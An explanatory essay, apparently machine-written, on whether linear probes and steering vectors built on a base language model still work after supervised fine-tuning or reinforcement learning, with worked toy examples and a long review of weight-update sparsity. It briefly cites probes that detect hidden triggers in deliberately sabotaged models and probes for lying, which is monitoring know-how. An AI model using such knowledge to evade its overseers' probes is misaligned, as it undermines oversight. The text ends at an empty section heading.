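# Probes and Steering Vectors After Reinforcement Learning and After Supervised Fine-Tuning

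## What does it mean for a probe or steering vector to survive further training?

Linear probes and steering vectors are tools for working with the internals of a large language model, a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. As the model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses activations to estimate a property of the text, such as whether a request is harmful. A steering vector is a list of numbers that an operator adds to the activations while the model runs to change the model's behavior, for instance to make it refuse a request.

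Researchers often build probes and steering vectors on a base model, which has only been pretrained on a large body of text. Few people use base models directly. Developers turn them into chat assistants and reasoning models through further training, which changes their weights somewhat. A probe or vector made on the base model may or may not still work on the resulting model. The answer could depend on whether the developer used supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to reproduce example texts, or reinforcement learning, where it learns from rewards for texts it generates.

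### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes them in a way that much later work on probes relies on. Each token starts out as a vector. Each layer computes something from a linear projection of that vector and adds the result back. The running total is called the residual stream, and at any depth it equals the starting vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Whatever one layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it, so a researcher can record the vector at a chosen layer and expect it to contain much of what the model has computed about the text. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, the vector has 4,096 numbers per token.

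Elhage and colleagues also note that these coordinates have no special meaning. Someone could rotate the whole residual stream, and every matrix that reads from or writes to it, without changing the model's behavior. There is therefore no reason to expect two separately pretrained models to represent the same concept in the same direction. A successor is more likely to share directions with its base model, because its training starts from the base model's weights and therefore its coordinates. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) cites a 2024 Anthropic result consistent with this, in which directions that detected hidden triggers in deliberately sabotaged models carried over between models with the same base but not between models with different bases.

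### A probe in two dimensions

Suppose a model's residual stream holds only two numbers, and we record its activations on eight requests. The four harmless requests have activations (0, 1), (0, 3), (2, 1) and (2, 3), which average to (1, 2). The four harmful ones have (4, 1), (4, 3), (6, 1) and (6, 3), which average to (5, 2). Subtracting the first average from the second gives (4, 0). This is a concept direction, a direction in activation space along which a concept, here harmfulness, varies. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) used this difference of means to find a direction for truth from true and false statements, such as claims about which country a city is in.

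A linear probe turns a direction into a score:

score = w·x + b

Here x is the activation, w is a vector of weights and b is an offset. With w = (4, 0) and b = −12, the point halfway between the two averages scores zero. The harmless requests score −12, −12, −4 and −4, and the harmful ones score 4, 4, 12 and 12. The probe classifies any request that scores above the threshold of zero as harmful, so it gets all eight right.

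*Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) defines the difference-of-means probe without an offset, so its boundary passes through the origin. On the invented data, that version would flag two harmless requests. It works properly only if the researcher first subtracts the average activation from every point, and further training may change that average.

Probe papers mostly report AUC, the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. In the toy data, the harmful request scores higher in all 16 harmful–harmless pairs, so the AUC is 1. Guessing gives 0.5. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, not on the threshold.

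Some probes are fitted by logistic regression, the standard statistical method for a yes-or-no label, instead of by difference of means. Tsatsos averages the activations over the last eight tokens of a prompt, rescales each coordinate, and fits w and b this way. On the round clouds above, both methods give the same direction. Marks and Tegmark describe a case where they differ. If another feature varies in the data and its direction overlaps with the concept's, logistic regression tilts w away from that feature to separate the classes better, while the difference of means still points along the concept's direction. Marks and Tegmark found that difference-of-means probes generalised about as well as the alternatives and identified directions with more causal influence on the model's output. So the best vector for classifying need not be the best one for steering.

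Steering itself is one line of arithmetic. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, write it as

h' = h + αv

where h is the activation, v the steering vector and α the strength. With a refusal direction as v, a positive α pushes the model towards refusing and a negative α towards complying. Suppose the later layers of the invented model produce a refusal whenever the first number exceeds 3. Adding v = (4, 0) to the harmless request at (2, 1) gives (6, 1), and the model now refuses a harmless request. Probing only shows that the information is present at that layer. Steering shows that later layers use it.

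### What the further training consists of

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on pairs of prompts and example responses, raising the probability of each response's tokens given its prompt. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that trainers leave the prompt's tokens out of the objective so that the model learns to answer questions rather than write them. Distillation, in the sense relevant to probes, is SFT on text from a stronger model. DeepSeek made its distilled reasoning models by fine-tuning smaller open models on about 800,000 samples that it had curated with its large reasoning model R1, and it used no reinforcement learning in that step.

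In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own training text. It samples responses, a reward function scores them, and the update makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The source of the reward varies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their preferences and score new responses. The usual objective also includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, though Lambert reports that many developers dropped this penalty for long reasoning runs. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the answer. If the prompt asks for the sum of all primes below 20, a response that ends in 77 gets a reward of 1 and any other gets 0. For code, the program runs unit tests.

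*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) describes Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) as the dominant algorithm for training reasoning models. GRPO samples a group of answers to one problem and scores each. It then computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If one of four answers is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43, so the right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The update raises the probability of every token in the right answer and lowers it in the others, with a cap on how much a change in probability within one batch can improve the training objective. If all four answers are right, or all four wrong, every advantage is zero and the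 model learns nothing from that problem. Training cycles through the same problems hundreds or thousands of times in steps so small that, as Miahi and Belilovsky found, one step leaves about 99% of the weights unchanged at the precision the model runs in.

Preference optimisation uses the same kind of human or machine comparisons as RLHF, but without a reward model or sampling. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains on fixed pairs of a better and a worse response, widening the gap between their probabilities relative to a frozen copy of the starting model. Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO) drops the frozen copy and adds a term, closely resembling SFT, that raises the probability of the better response. Lambert does not class DPO as RL, but some papers do, so it is worth checking whether a claim about "RL" and probes includes DPO.

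RLHF and RLVR train on on-policy data, meaning text sampled from the model in training. SFT, distillation and standard preference optimisation train on existing text, most of it from other writers or other models. A model already gives fairly high probability to its own text, so training on that text may require smaller internal changes than training on someone else's. This is a reason to expect the two families to affect probes differently. The distinction is not exact. Large RL runs often use samples from a slightly older version of the model, because waiting for fresh ones leaves hardware idle. Some preference datasets include responses from the model in training. In on-policy distillation, now common, the student writes the text and a teacher model scores each token.

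Chat models normally receive SFT first and preference training or RL afterwards, which makes it hard to tell what each method does. The open recipe Tülu 3 used about a million SFT examples, then about a million preference pairs, then RLVR on roughly 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek-R1 went through a short SFT stage, a long RL stage, SFT on about 800,000 samples and then RL again. Comparing a base model with its chat version therefore measures the combined effect of several stages, and a probe that breaks could have broken at any of them. Nguyen and colleagues avoid this by training three base models separately with SFT, SFT on reasoning chains, and ORPO. Their study has no RL arm because they left out methods that generate data during training, which would have kept the conditions from matching.

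### Four things "still works" can mean

A transferred probe is fitted on the base model and applied unchanged to a successor, while the successor's own probe is fitted on the successor itself. A claim that a probe or steering vector survived further training can mean that the transferred probe still ranks examples correctly, that its threshold still fits, that the concept direction has not rotated when recomputed on the successor, or that the steering vector still changes behaviour. Rotation is the angle between the old and new directions.

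Three invented successors of the two-dimensional model show how these differ. In the "shifted" model, every activation has moved by (4, 0), and the later layers have adjusted so that refusal now starts when the first number exceeds 7. In the "turned" model, the harmless requests haven't moved, but the harmful ones have moved up by 3, to an average of (5, 5), and the later layers now trigger refusal when the second number exceeds 3.5. In the "spread" model, both averages and the refusal rule are unchanged, but each request lies three units to the left or right of its class average instead of one.

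| Successor | AUC of transferred probe | Correct at old threshold | Rotation | Does adding v = (4, 0) make the model refuse harmless requests? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted | 1 | 4 of 8 | 0° | Yes |
| Turned | 1 | 8 of 8 | 37° | No |
| Spread | 0.75 | 4 of 8 | 0° | Not all of them, unless α exceeds 1.25 |

In the shifted successor, the harmless requests now score 4, 4, 12 and 12, which is what the harmful ones used to score. The requests are still ranked in the same order, but the probe now flags all of them. Subtracting the successor's average activation would fix this without new labels, provided the mix of harmful and harmless requests is about the same as before. Thresholds are fragile in real models too, even when only the data changes. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in one test set, but on the same base models it caught 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts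 in another, even though the AUC on that second set was still 0.67 to 0.84.

The reverse happens in the turned successor, where the concept direction is now (4, 3), 37° away from (4, 0), but every score is unchanged because the probe's weight on the second number is zero. Tsatsos states the general rule that a probe responds only to the part of an activation that lies along w. In a 4,096-dimensional space, activations can therefore move in 4,095 dimensions perpendicular to w without changing the score.

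Rotation does still cost something compared with the successor's own probe. Along the new direction the class averages lie 5 units apart, and along the old one only 4, a share of 0.8, which is the cosine of 37°. Tsatsos derives this as a general prediction for two round Gaussian clouds of equal size, and converts separation into AUC with the formula

AUC = Φ(d'/√2)

where d' is the distance between the class averages in units of their spread and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Going from d' = 5 to d' = 4 lowers the AUC from 0.9998 to 0.998, which nobody would notice. With weaker classes, going from 2 to 1.6 lowers it from 0.92 to 0.87. The same angle can be harmless for one probe and a real loss for another, and this is one reason why Tsatsos could find rotations above 30° in distilled models alongside almost no change in AUC.

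In the spread successor, the direction has not rotated, but the transferred probe does worse, with the harmful request scoring higher in only 12 of the 16 pairs. A difference-of-means probe fitted on this successor would point the same way and also get 0.75, so the drop comes from the concept becoming harder to read by this method, not from the transfer. Without the successor's own probe as a reference, the drop would look like a failed transfer.

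Steering depends on how the later layers use the activation, which the other three measures leave out. In the turned successor, adding v moves the harmless request at (2, 1) to (6, 1). The transferred probe's score rises from −4 to 12, well into the harmful range, but the model still answers. Adding the successor's own direction (4, 3) would make it refuse. If the later layers had kept using the first number, the old vector would have worked despite the 37° angle between the two directions. Measurements on the eight points can't distinguish these cases, so we have to run the model with the vector added. Even when the direction is right, an α tuned on the base model can be too weak on a successor, as the spread successor shows. Activation sizes differ between layers and between models, and Nguyen and colleagues divide their refusal directions by the average activation length at each layer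 before comparing their magnitudes.

### What reuse saves

Tsatsos estimates that a single probe needs a few hundred labelled examples and one matrix multiplication per input. Refitting probes for every concept and every release takes much more work, because each refit means collecting labelled prompts, extracting activations from the new model and fitting again. Each of the four base models Tsatsos studied had at least two successors within months.

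That may somewhat overstate how much labelling is needed. If the label describes the input, such as whether a request is harmful, the same labelled set works for every later model, and only the activations have to be collected again. But if the label describes the model's own conduct, such as whether it lied in a given answer, the new model has to produce new answers and someone has to label them. Reusing an old probe is therefore most valuable in the second case.

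Researchers also use frozen probes to measure change. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) fits probes on 1,600 examples to detect whether a model treats a statement as real. On held-out data, the probes reach an AUC of 0.947 for the open model Qwen3-14B and 0.966 for Llama-3.3-70B. The paper then applies the same probes to later fine-tuned versions and reports the change in score as "probe drift". Using the same probes makes the versions comparable, but a change in score could mean either that fine-tuning changed what the model treats as real or that it moved the activations so that the old probe no longer measures this. Telling these apart requires fitting a probe on the fine-tuned version itself.

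## How many weights does each kind of training change, and why?

Training changes a model's responses only by changing its weights, so the simplest way to compare SFT with RL is to count the weights each one changes. In released models, SFT usually changes more than 80% of the weights, while RL usually changes fewer than half. Much of that gap comes from factors other than the reward, including whose text the model trains on, how large the training steps are and how precisely each weight is stored.

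### Counting unchanged weights

Update sparsity is the fraction of weights that are the same before and after training:

sparsity = 1 − (number of weights that changed) / (total number of weights)

If a model has 8 billion weights and training changes 2 billion of them, the sparsity of the update is 75%. The model itself is not sparse, because almost all of its weights are still nonzero.

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compares released models with the checkpoints they started from, counting two weights as equal if they differ by at most 0.00001. Across ten models trained with what the paper classes as RL, between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights stayed the same. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to more than 8,000 steps of RLVR, 86.0% were unchanged. The SFT stages examined left only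 6% to 15% unchanged. The paper defines RL broadly. Six of the ten models were trained by preference optimisation on fixed data, and only four learned from their own fresh samples.

The tolerance of 0.00001 also inflates some of the figures for unchanged weights. Nearly all of these models store weights in bfloat16, which has 128 evenly spaced values between each power of two and the next, so the values get closer together towards zero. Below about 0.002, neighbouring values are less than 0.00001 apart, so a weight that small can change and still be counted as unchanged. When Mukherjee and colleagues tightened the tolerance a thousandfold, the share of weights counted as unchanged fell from 96% to 72% in one preference-trained model, and from 81% to 52% in a model trained with PPO, an older RL algorithm. At that setting, the share ranged from 50% to 88% across their twelve checkpoints.

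Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, avoided the problem with a relative test. They counted a weight as unchanged if its values before and after training differ by at most 0.1% of the larger one. Neighbouring bfloat16 values always differ by more than 0.39%, so a weight passes only if its stored value is identical. The table shows some of their results.

| Starting model | Further training | Weights unchanged |
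|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | Distillation from DeepSeek-R1 | 2.8% |
| The distilled 1.5B model | RLVR, five separate releases | 36.3% to 53.8% |
| Qwen3-8B base | SFT on math and code | 0.6% |
| The 8B model after that SFT | RLVR on math and code | 69.5% |
| Qwen3-8B base | RLVR on math, two separate models | 79.7% and 79.9% |
| Qwen3-14B base | SFT on math | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-14B base | RLVR on math | 68.3% |
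| Qwen3-30B-A3B | RLVR on math | 91.7% |

Across the whole set of models, SFT left 0.6% to 18.8% of the weights unchanged and RLVR left 36% to 92%. The stricter count lowers the RLVR figures, but they remain above the SFT figures. The fairest comparison is the 14B pair, because both models started from the same base and reached similar scores on the kind of math they trained on. The two lowest RLVR figures, 36.3% and 38.4%, come from long runs on mixed data, and more weights change as training gets longer.

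The distilled model stands out for anyone who wants to reuse a probe. Distillation from a reasoning model changed 97% of its stored weights, and the RLVR that followed changed about half to two thirds.

### Where the changes fall

Mukherjee and colleagues examined two models layer by layer and found that the sparse updates were spread across the layers. Almost every weight matrix had a similar share of changed weights, except the layer normalization parameters, which rescale activations and barely changed. *Sparsity Curse* (2026), a later comparison of SFT and RLVR on open checkpoints, instead reports that most RL updates fall in the intermediate layers. Probes often read from those layers, so the disagreement matters here.

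The changes also span many directions. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in which it acts, and Mukherjee and colleagues found that RL updates had 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum rank. At 99.5%, an update to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has a rank above 4,000, whereas LoRA, a popular method, restricts the update to a rank of perhaps 8 or 64 to save resources. But a tiny component adds as much to the rank as a large one. *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied distillation on the student's own text and found that the few largest components of the update retained most of the gain in reasoning.

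To test whether the changed weights are the ones that matter, Mukherjee and colleagues recorded which weights a full run had changed, then trained again from the starting checkpoint with all the other weights frozen. They did this once with DPO and once with PRIME, an RL method that also rewards intermediate reasoning steps. The restricted runs did slightly better than the full ones. With DPO they averaged 41.9 against 40.3 over five benchmarks, and with PRIME they scored 72.2 against 69.8 on a math test.

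The paper also reports that the restricted and full runs ended with 94.0% (DPO) and 90.5% (PRIME) of their weights equal, and concludes that the two procedures produce nearly the same model. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the frozen weights match almost by definition. If the sparsity was close to that of the released models (81% for DPO and 77% for PRIME), then about two thirds of the trainable weights matched in the DPO run and somewhat under 60% in the PRIME run. All the trainable weights matched at a looser tolerance of 0.0001.

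Different RL runs on the same model also tend to change some of the same weights. When Mukherjee and colleagues changed only the random seed, 60% of the weights changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance. Zhu and colleagues compared five RLVR models that all started from the distilled 1.5B model but used different data and algorithms. In a middle layer, the weights changed in both of two runs made up 55% to 60% of those changed in either, modestly above the 37% to 47% expected by chance.

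Two training runs can change the same weights in different directions. *Sparsity Curse* found that the updates of two RL models at the same layer were nearly orthogonal, whereas SFT updates had directions in common. If one run changes four weights by (+1, +1, −1, −1) and another changes the same four by (+1, −1, +1, −1), the locations overlap completely but the updates are orthogonal. So knowing which weights one RL run changed is little help in predicting how another run will change them.

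### On-policy text against other people's text

SFT and RL usually differ in whose text they train on as well as in their objective. Mukherjee and colleagues tried to separate these two factors by looking at the less usual combinations: SFT on text close to what the model would write, and preference optimisation on text far from it.

For familiar SFT data, they used rejection sampling. The model answers training problems, a checker discards the wrong answers, and the model then trains on the rest with ordinary SFT. For unfamiliar preference data, they used DPO without the usual first stage of SFT, which gets the model used to that kind of text.

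| Method | Training text | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| SFT after one round of rejection sampling (Qwen2.5-Math-7B) | Model's own | 91.2% |
| SFT with repeated rejection sampling (Qwen2.5-Math-7B) | Model's own | 69.4% |
| DPO after SFT (Llama-3.1-8B) | Fixed, but familiar | 81.4% |
| SFT (Llama-3.1-8B) | Unfamiliar | 6.8% |
| DPO without prior SFT (Llama-3.1-8B and Zephyr-7B) | Unfamiliar | 6.8% and 7.7% |

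The rows group by text rather than by method. Mukherjee and colleagues also trained a model with GRPO twice, once with a penalty for moving away from the starting model and once without. Sparsity was 69.8% with the penalty and 68.8% without it, so the penalty had almost no effect on how many weights changed.

Work on on-policy distillation supports the same conclusion. On-policy distillation provides a signal at every token, and Yu and colleagues still found sparse updates. This suggests that RL updates are not sparse merely because a single reward per answer carries little information. *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) confirms their finding. In each of the nine teacher–student families it covers, at least one version that supervised only 0.01% to 0.1% of the tokens changed about 10% of the weights and did at least as well as full supervision. Fewer supervised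 tokens generally meant fewer changed weights, so the amount of signal does have some effect.

I would draw the line between on-policy and off-policy text rather than between RL and SFT, but I have two reservations. The rows in the table differ in more than their text, since they come from different models and several are public checkpoints with their own training settings. Mukherjee and colleagues' list also includes a counterexample. Two ORPO models started from the pretrained Mistral-7B, with no SFT stage, and learned from fixed preference pairs. If off-policy text led to dense updates, theirs should have been dense, but 76.9% of the weights stayed the same in one model and 53.2% in the other.

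### Rounding

The most concrete explanation for why RL changes so few weights is the number format used to store them. Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of weights receive a non-zero gradient at each GRPO step, even though about 99% of the stored weights don't change. Mukherjee and colleagues described around 70% of the weights in one run as untouched throughout training, but this is true only of the stored values.

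Training software usually keeps two copies of each weight. It adds each training update to a 32-bit master copy, then rounds that copy to bfloat16 to run the model. The bfloat16 copy changes only when the master copy has moved far enough to round to a different value, roughly |w|/256 for a weight w.

Take a weight of 0.01. Its threshold is about 0.01/256 = 0.000039. Miahi and Belilovsky used a learning rate of 0.000003, and with Adam, the standard optimiser, a typical step is about as large as the learning rate. After one step the master copy is at 0.010003 and the bfloat16 copy hasn't moved. It takes about 13 steps in the same direction to cover 0.000039, and then the bfloat16 copy jumps to the next available value, about 0.00006 away. (The rule of |w|/256 is approximate. At exactly this size, half the gap between neighbouring values is 0.000031, so 10 or 11 steps would do.)

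Smaller weights change more easily. A weight of 0.0005 has a threshold of 0.000002, so one step can change it, while a weight of 0.3 needs about 390 steps in the same direction. In the five models that Miahi and Belilovsky measured, the median weight was between 0.010 and 0.018, and 95% to 98% of weights were too large for one typical step to change them.

This also explains how a run can change 30% of the weights when each step changes only 1%. The 99% figure comes from comparing consecutive steps, while the figures for released models come from comparing the beginning and end of training. Drifts too small to show up in a single step add up over hundreds of steps.

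Several results support the rounding explanation. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity disappeared. Miahi and Belilovsky found the same trend when they varied the learning rate. They also cite work by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal in which training entirely in 32-bit precision eliminated the sparsity. Zhu and colleagues note that the extra precision didn't improve task performance.

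Rounding alone can't explain the difference between RL and SFT, however, because developers store SFT models in bfloat16 too. Miahi and Belilovsky argue that RL needs smaller steps. In their GRPO runs, learning rates above about 0.000005 made training unstable, and SFT usually runs at higher rates. If so, SFT with a small enough learning rate should also lose much of its update to rounding. Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026) provide some evidence for this in *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training*. They studied training that applies updates directly to bfloat16 weights, without a master copy, and argue that the share of weights that change then grows in proportion to the learning rate. In SFT runs, the share of the intended improvement that survived rounding also grew roughly in proportion to the learning rate until it levelled off. With 32-bit master weights,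 no part of the update is lost.

The learning rate is therefore an alternative to the on-policy explanation, and could explain the ORPO models if their developers used a low one. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to train two copies of one model with SFT at the same learning rate and for the same number of steps, one on text the model generated and the other on text from another source.

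### The optimiser

Small steps add up faster when they agree in direction, and RL and SFT may differ greatly in how much their steps agree. In *Do We Need Adam?* (2026), Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues compared each gradient with the running average of earlier ones. The cosine similarity was 0.997 in SFT, so the two pointed almost the same way, but it was essentially zero (−0.007) in RLVR. If successive steps point in unrelated directions, the distance a weight moves grows only with the square root of the number of steps. The weight of 0.01 in the example above would then need around 13² ≈ 170 steps to drift as far as 13 steps in the same direction would take it. This is one comparison on one training setup, but it suggests that on-policy training may leave more weights unchanged even at the same learning rate.

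The number of weights that change also depends on the optimiser. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, so weights with tiny gradients barely move. Adam divides by the recent size of each weight's own gradients, so weights with small gradients take steps about as large as the others. Miahi and Belilovsky hadn't tested SGD and warned that their results might not carry over to it. Mukherjee and colleagues ran RLVR with both optimisers, again counting weights as equal within 0.00001. On Qwen3-8B, 91.3% of the weights were unchanged with AdamW, the usual variant of Adam, and 99.99% with SGD.

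They then removed AdamW's momentum and step rescaling one at a time. SGD with momentum (a running average of gradients) also left 99.99% of weights unchanged, while RMSProp, which rescales steps as Adam does but has no momentum, left 86.5% unchanged. The rescaling therefore spreads the changes across more weights.

The models trained with SGD did about as well as those trained with AdamW. On six benchmarks, the 8B model averaged 55.8 with SGD and 55.6 with AdamW when answers were capped at 3,000 tokens, and 70.0 and 69.5 when the cap was 8,000. On coding tests, a 1.7B model did clearly better with SGD. In a longer run of 500 steps on increasingly hard tasks, the two models again scored nearly the same, though SGD left 99.8% of the weights unchanged, compared with 86.7% for AdamW.

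So two models can learn about as much while one of them changes hundreds of times fewer stored weights. I think this is the best reason not to use sparsity to measure how much training has changed a model. Sparsity depends partly on the optimiser, and SGD needed a much larger learning rate to learn about as much, so the weights that did change may have changed by more.

### The three gates

Zhu and colleagues think that RL tends to change particular parts of the model, and that rounding makes this underlying tendency visible. They describe three successive "gates" that an update passes through.

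The first gate limits the size of the step. In on-policy RL, the update reweights answers that the model already gives, so its output distribution can move only a little at a time. They measure that movement with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. If one step changes the distribution by at most K, then under some smoothness assumptions the change Δ in the weights obeys

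‖Δ‖ ≤ √(2K/μ)

where μ is the least sensitivity of the outputs to any of the changes under consideration. To halve the largest possible weight change, K has to fall to a quarter. The bound doesn't need an explicit KL penalty, because the cap that RL algorithms put on probability changes within a batch has a similar effect. This fits the result that Mukherjee and colleagues got when they dropped the penalty from GRPO. SFT has no such limit, since its target is a fixed text that may be far from anything the model would write. The bound applies to single steps, though, and thousands of small steps can still add up to a large change.

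The second gate determines where the step goes. A standard decomposition writes any weight matrix as a sum of simple components ordered by size, and the largest ones, the principal components, do most of the matrix's work. Zhu and colleagues argue that changes along these directions disturb the model's outputs most, so a step with a limited KL budget mostly avoids them. A theorem by Wedin bounds the effect: the sine of the angle by which the principal directions turn is at most the size of the update divided by the gap between the principal components and the rest. An update of size 0.1 with a gap of 1 can turn them by no more than about 6 degrees. (These are directions in a weight matrix, and a concept direction in the activations need not turn by the same angle.)

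The third gate is the rounding that Miahi and Belilovsky describe. It hides small changes wherever the weights are large.

In Qwen3-8B, RLVR barely changed the principal directions or the sizes of the components, while SFT changed both much more. Zhu and colleagues also found small rotations in RL-trained agents and in models trained with DPO and SimPO. They defined a matrix's "principal weights" as its largest entries after discarding its minor components. RL changed these less often than chance would predict and changed small-magnitude weights more often.

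However, rounding alone would produce much of this pattern. A large weight needs a bigger update than a small one before its stored value changes, so any method that takes small, even steps will appear to avoid large weights, which presumably include most principal weights.

Zhu and colleagues altered two layers of a Qwen3-4B model without changing its behavior. They rotated some of the matrices and, in one layer, also reordered the attention heads (parallel units within a layer). When they ran RL again, the overlap between the positions changed in this run and in an ordinary run fell to chance in the altered layers but stayed high in every other layer. They interpret this as causal evidence that the geometry of the pretrained model guides the updates. The result does show that the pretrained matrix determines where changes appear. But a rotation also changes which individual entries are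 small, and reordering the heads moves the same weights to new positions, so the overlap would also fall under the rounding account.

Better evidence for the second gate comes from restricting which weights RL can update. When Zhu and colleagues let RL update only the half of the weights they had marked as principal, the model's outputs moved away from the starting model more slowly than under any other restriction, and accuracy suffered. When they allowed only non-principal and small weights to change, about 70% of the total, training closely followed the unrestricted run. They also compared ordinary LoRA with PiSSA, a variant that starts from the principal directions. PiSSA brought no clear gain and often collapsed at high learning rates. Both methods train separate small matrices, so rounding of the large pretrained weights is less likely to explain this result. I suspect the preference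 for minor directions is real, but the counts of changed weights exaggerate it.

### The Fisher bound

The most recent explanation goes back to the gradient. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity Through the Lens of Fisher*, start from a quantity called the diagonal Fisher information. For weight i it is

F_i = average of (∂ log π(y|x) / ∂θ_i)²

where π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, θ_i is the weight, and the average runs over answers that the model itself generates. If F_i is small, nudging the weight hardly affects how likely the model is to give its usual answers. Nothing in the definition depends on a reward or a teacher.

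They prove that the expected gradient g_i of the training objective obeys

|g_i| ≤ scale × √F_i

for SFT, on-policy RL and on-policy distillation alike. The proof first writes each gradient as an average, over the model's own answers, of a training signal multiplied by the derivative in F_i. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then bounds the average of the product by the two factors' sizes. Only the scale depends on the method. In RL it is the standard deviation of the reward among answers to the same prompt. In SFT it measures the mismatch between the training text and what the model would write.

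These scales can differ widely. If the reward is 1 or 0 and the model solves a problem a quarter of the time, the RL scale is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.43, and it cannot exceed 0.5 at any pass rate. For SFT on a single demonstration that the model would produce with probability p, the scale is √(1/p − 1), which is 1 at p = 0.5 and about 10 at p = 0.01. A long reasoning trace by another model might have a probability of 10⁻²⁰ or far less, which makes the scale at least ten billion and the bound too loose to be useful. For SFT on the model's own correct answers (rejection sampling), the same pass rate of one quarter gives a scale of √(1/0.25 − 1) = 1.7. That is four times the RL value but far below the value for unfamiliar text, which matches the sparse updates that Mukherjee and colleagues found after rejection sampling.

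For SFT on unfamiliar text, the upper bound no longer guarantees small gradients. The gradients could in principle still be small, because an upper bound can't show that a gradient will be large.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether Fisher information identifies the weights that matter by training Qwen3-1.7B's base model with RL on math. Before training, the top 1% of weights by Fisher information included 47% of the top 1% by gradient size, compared with 1% for a random choice. They then selected weights by their initial Fisher information, froze the rest and trained. With only 0.1% of the weights free to change, the model achieved 85% of the improvement from full training, and with 5% it achieved 99%. Random selections of the same size did much worse. This is a stronger test than the earlier retraining experiment because Zhang and colleagues chose the weights before any RL. During full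 training, the set of high-Fisher weights stayed fairly stable, and 71% to 78% of the original members were still in it at later checkpoints.

They also suggest why Fisher information is low for most weights on the model's own text. At each position, a weight matters only if it changes the scores of the likely next tokens by different amounts. After "She drank a cup of", both "tea" and "coffee" are likely. A weight that makes all drinks more probable raises both scores together and hardly affects the choice between them. To check this, they compared the Fisher information under the model's own probabilities with what it would be if every token in the vocabulary were equally likely. The first was 16% of the second at the start of training and 4% after 1,000 steps, which suggests that changing most weights shifts the scores of likely tokens by similar amounts.

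The bound may not fully explain the counts of changed weights. Zhang and colleagues point out that it covers the expected gradient at one moment and leaves out noise, the optimiser and the accumulation of steps. With SGD the link is fairly direct, since a small gradient makes a small step, which rounding removes. With Adam the bound can matter only through noise, because Adam rescales the gradients and a uniformly small gradient would still produce full-sized steps. If a weight's expected gradient is tiny compared with the gradient's variation from batch to batch, the steps will keep changing direction and mostly cancel. The near-zero similarity between successive RLVR gradients suggests that this happens in RLVR.

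## Does a sparse weight change keep concept directions in place?

RL leaves most stored weights unchanged, but this doesn't guarantee that a base model's probes will still work afterward. Changing a few weights can move the activations on a given text a long way, and even a small movement in the activations can turn a concept direction sharply. The activations can also move a long way without changing a particular probe's scores.

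### From weights to probe scores

Take a probe with the score w·h + b, where h is the activation at the probe's layer on some text x. List all the model's weights as one long vector θ, and suppose training changes it by Δθ. With the text and the probe held fixed, a small change in the weights turns the activation into approximately

h + J(x)Δθ

where J(x) is the Jacobian, a table of derivatives with one row for each number in the activation and one column for each weight. The probe's score therefore changes by

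δ(x) ≈ wᵀJ(x)Δθ

Each entry of wᵀJ(x) is the sensitivity of the score to one weight on text x. The change in score is the sum, over all weights, of each weight's sensitivity times its change. If two weights have sensitivities of 3 and −2, changing them by +0.1 and −0.1 raises the score by 0.5, while changing both by +0.1 raises it by 0.1. Unchanged weights add nothing to the sum, so sparsity removes terms. But the total also depends on how far the other weights moved, how sensitive the score is to them, and whether their effects add up or cancel.

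The next step is to split δ(x) into a part c that is common to both classes and a part r(x) that differs between examples. Adding c to every score moves all the examples past the threshold together and leaves their order alone. The order of a harmful request p and a harmless request q changes only if the drift favors q by more than the original gap between them:

r(q) − r(p) > s(p) − s(q)

In the two-dimensional example from the first section, the drift in the shifted successor had only a common part, with c = 16. In the spread successor, c was zero, but half the requests in each class rose by 8 and the other half fell by 8, which put some harmless requests above harmful ones. The average drift was the same in both classes, so comparing class averages would not have revealed this overlap.

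Similarly, a difference-of-means concept direction changes by the average of J(x)Δθ over the harmful requests minus its average over the harmless ones, so any movement the classes share cancels out. Even a small remaining change can turn the direction a lot, because the distance between the class averages may be tiny compared with the length of the activations. Suppose the activations have a length of 100 and the class averages are 4 apart. If training moves the harmful activations by 3 at right angles to the concept direction and doesn't move the harmless ones, no activation moves by more than 3%, but the direction turns by 37°, as in the turned successor. If training moves every activation by the same vector of length 30, the direction doesn't turn at all.

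These formulas are first-order approximations. Over a long training run the sensitivities themselves change, and in the deepest layers the error may be large.

### One column against a million weights

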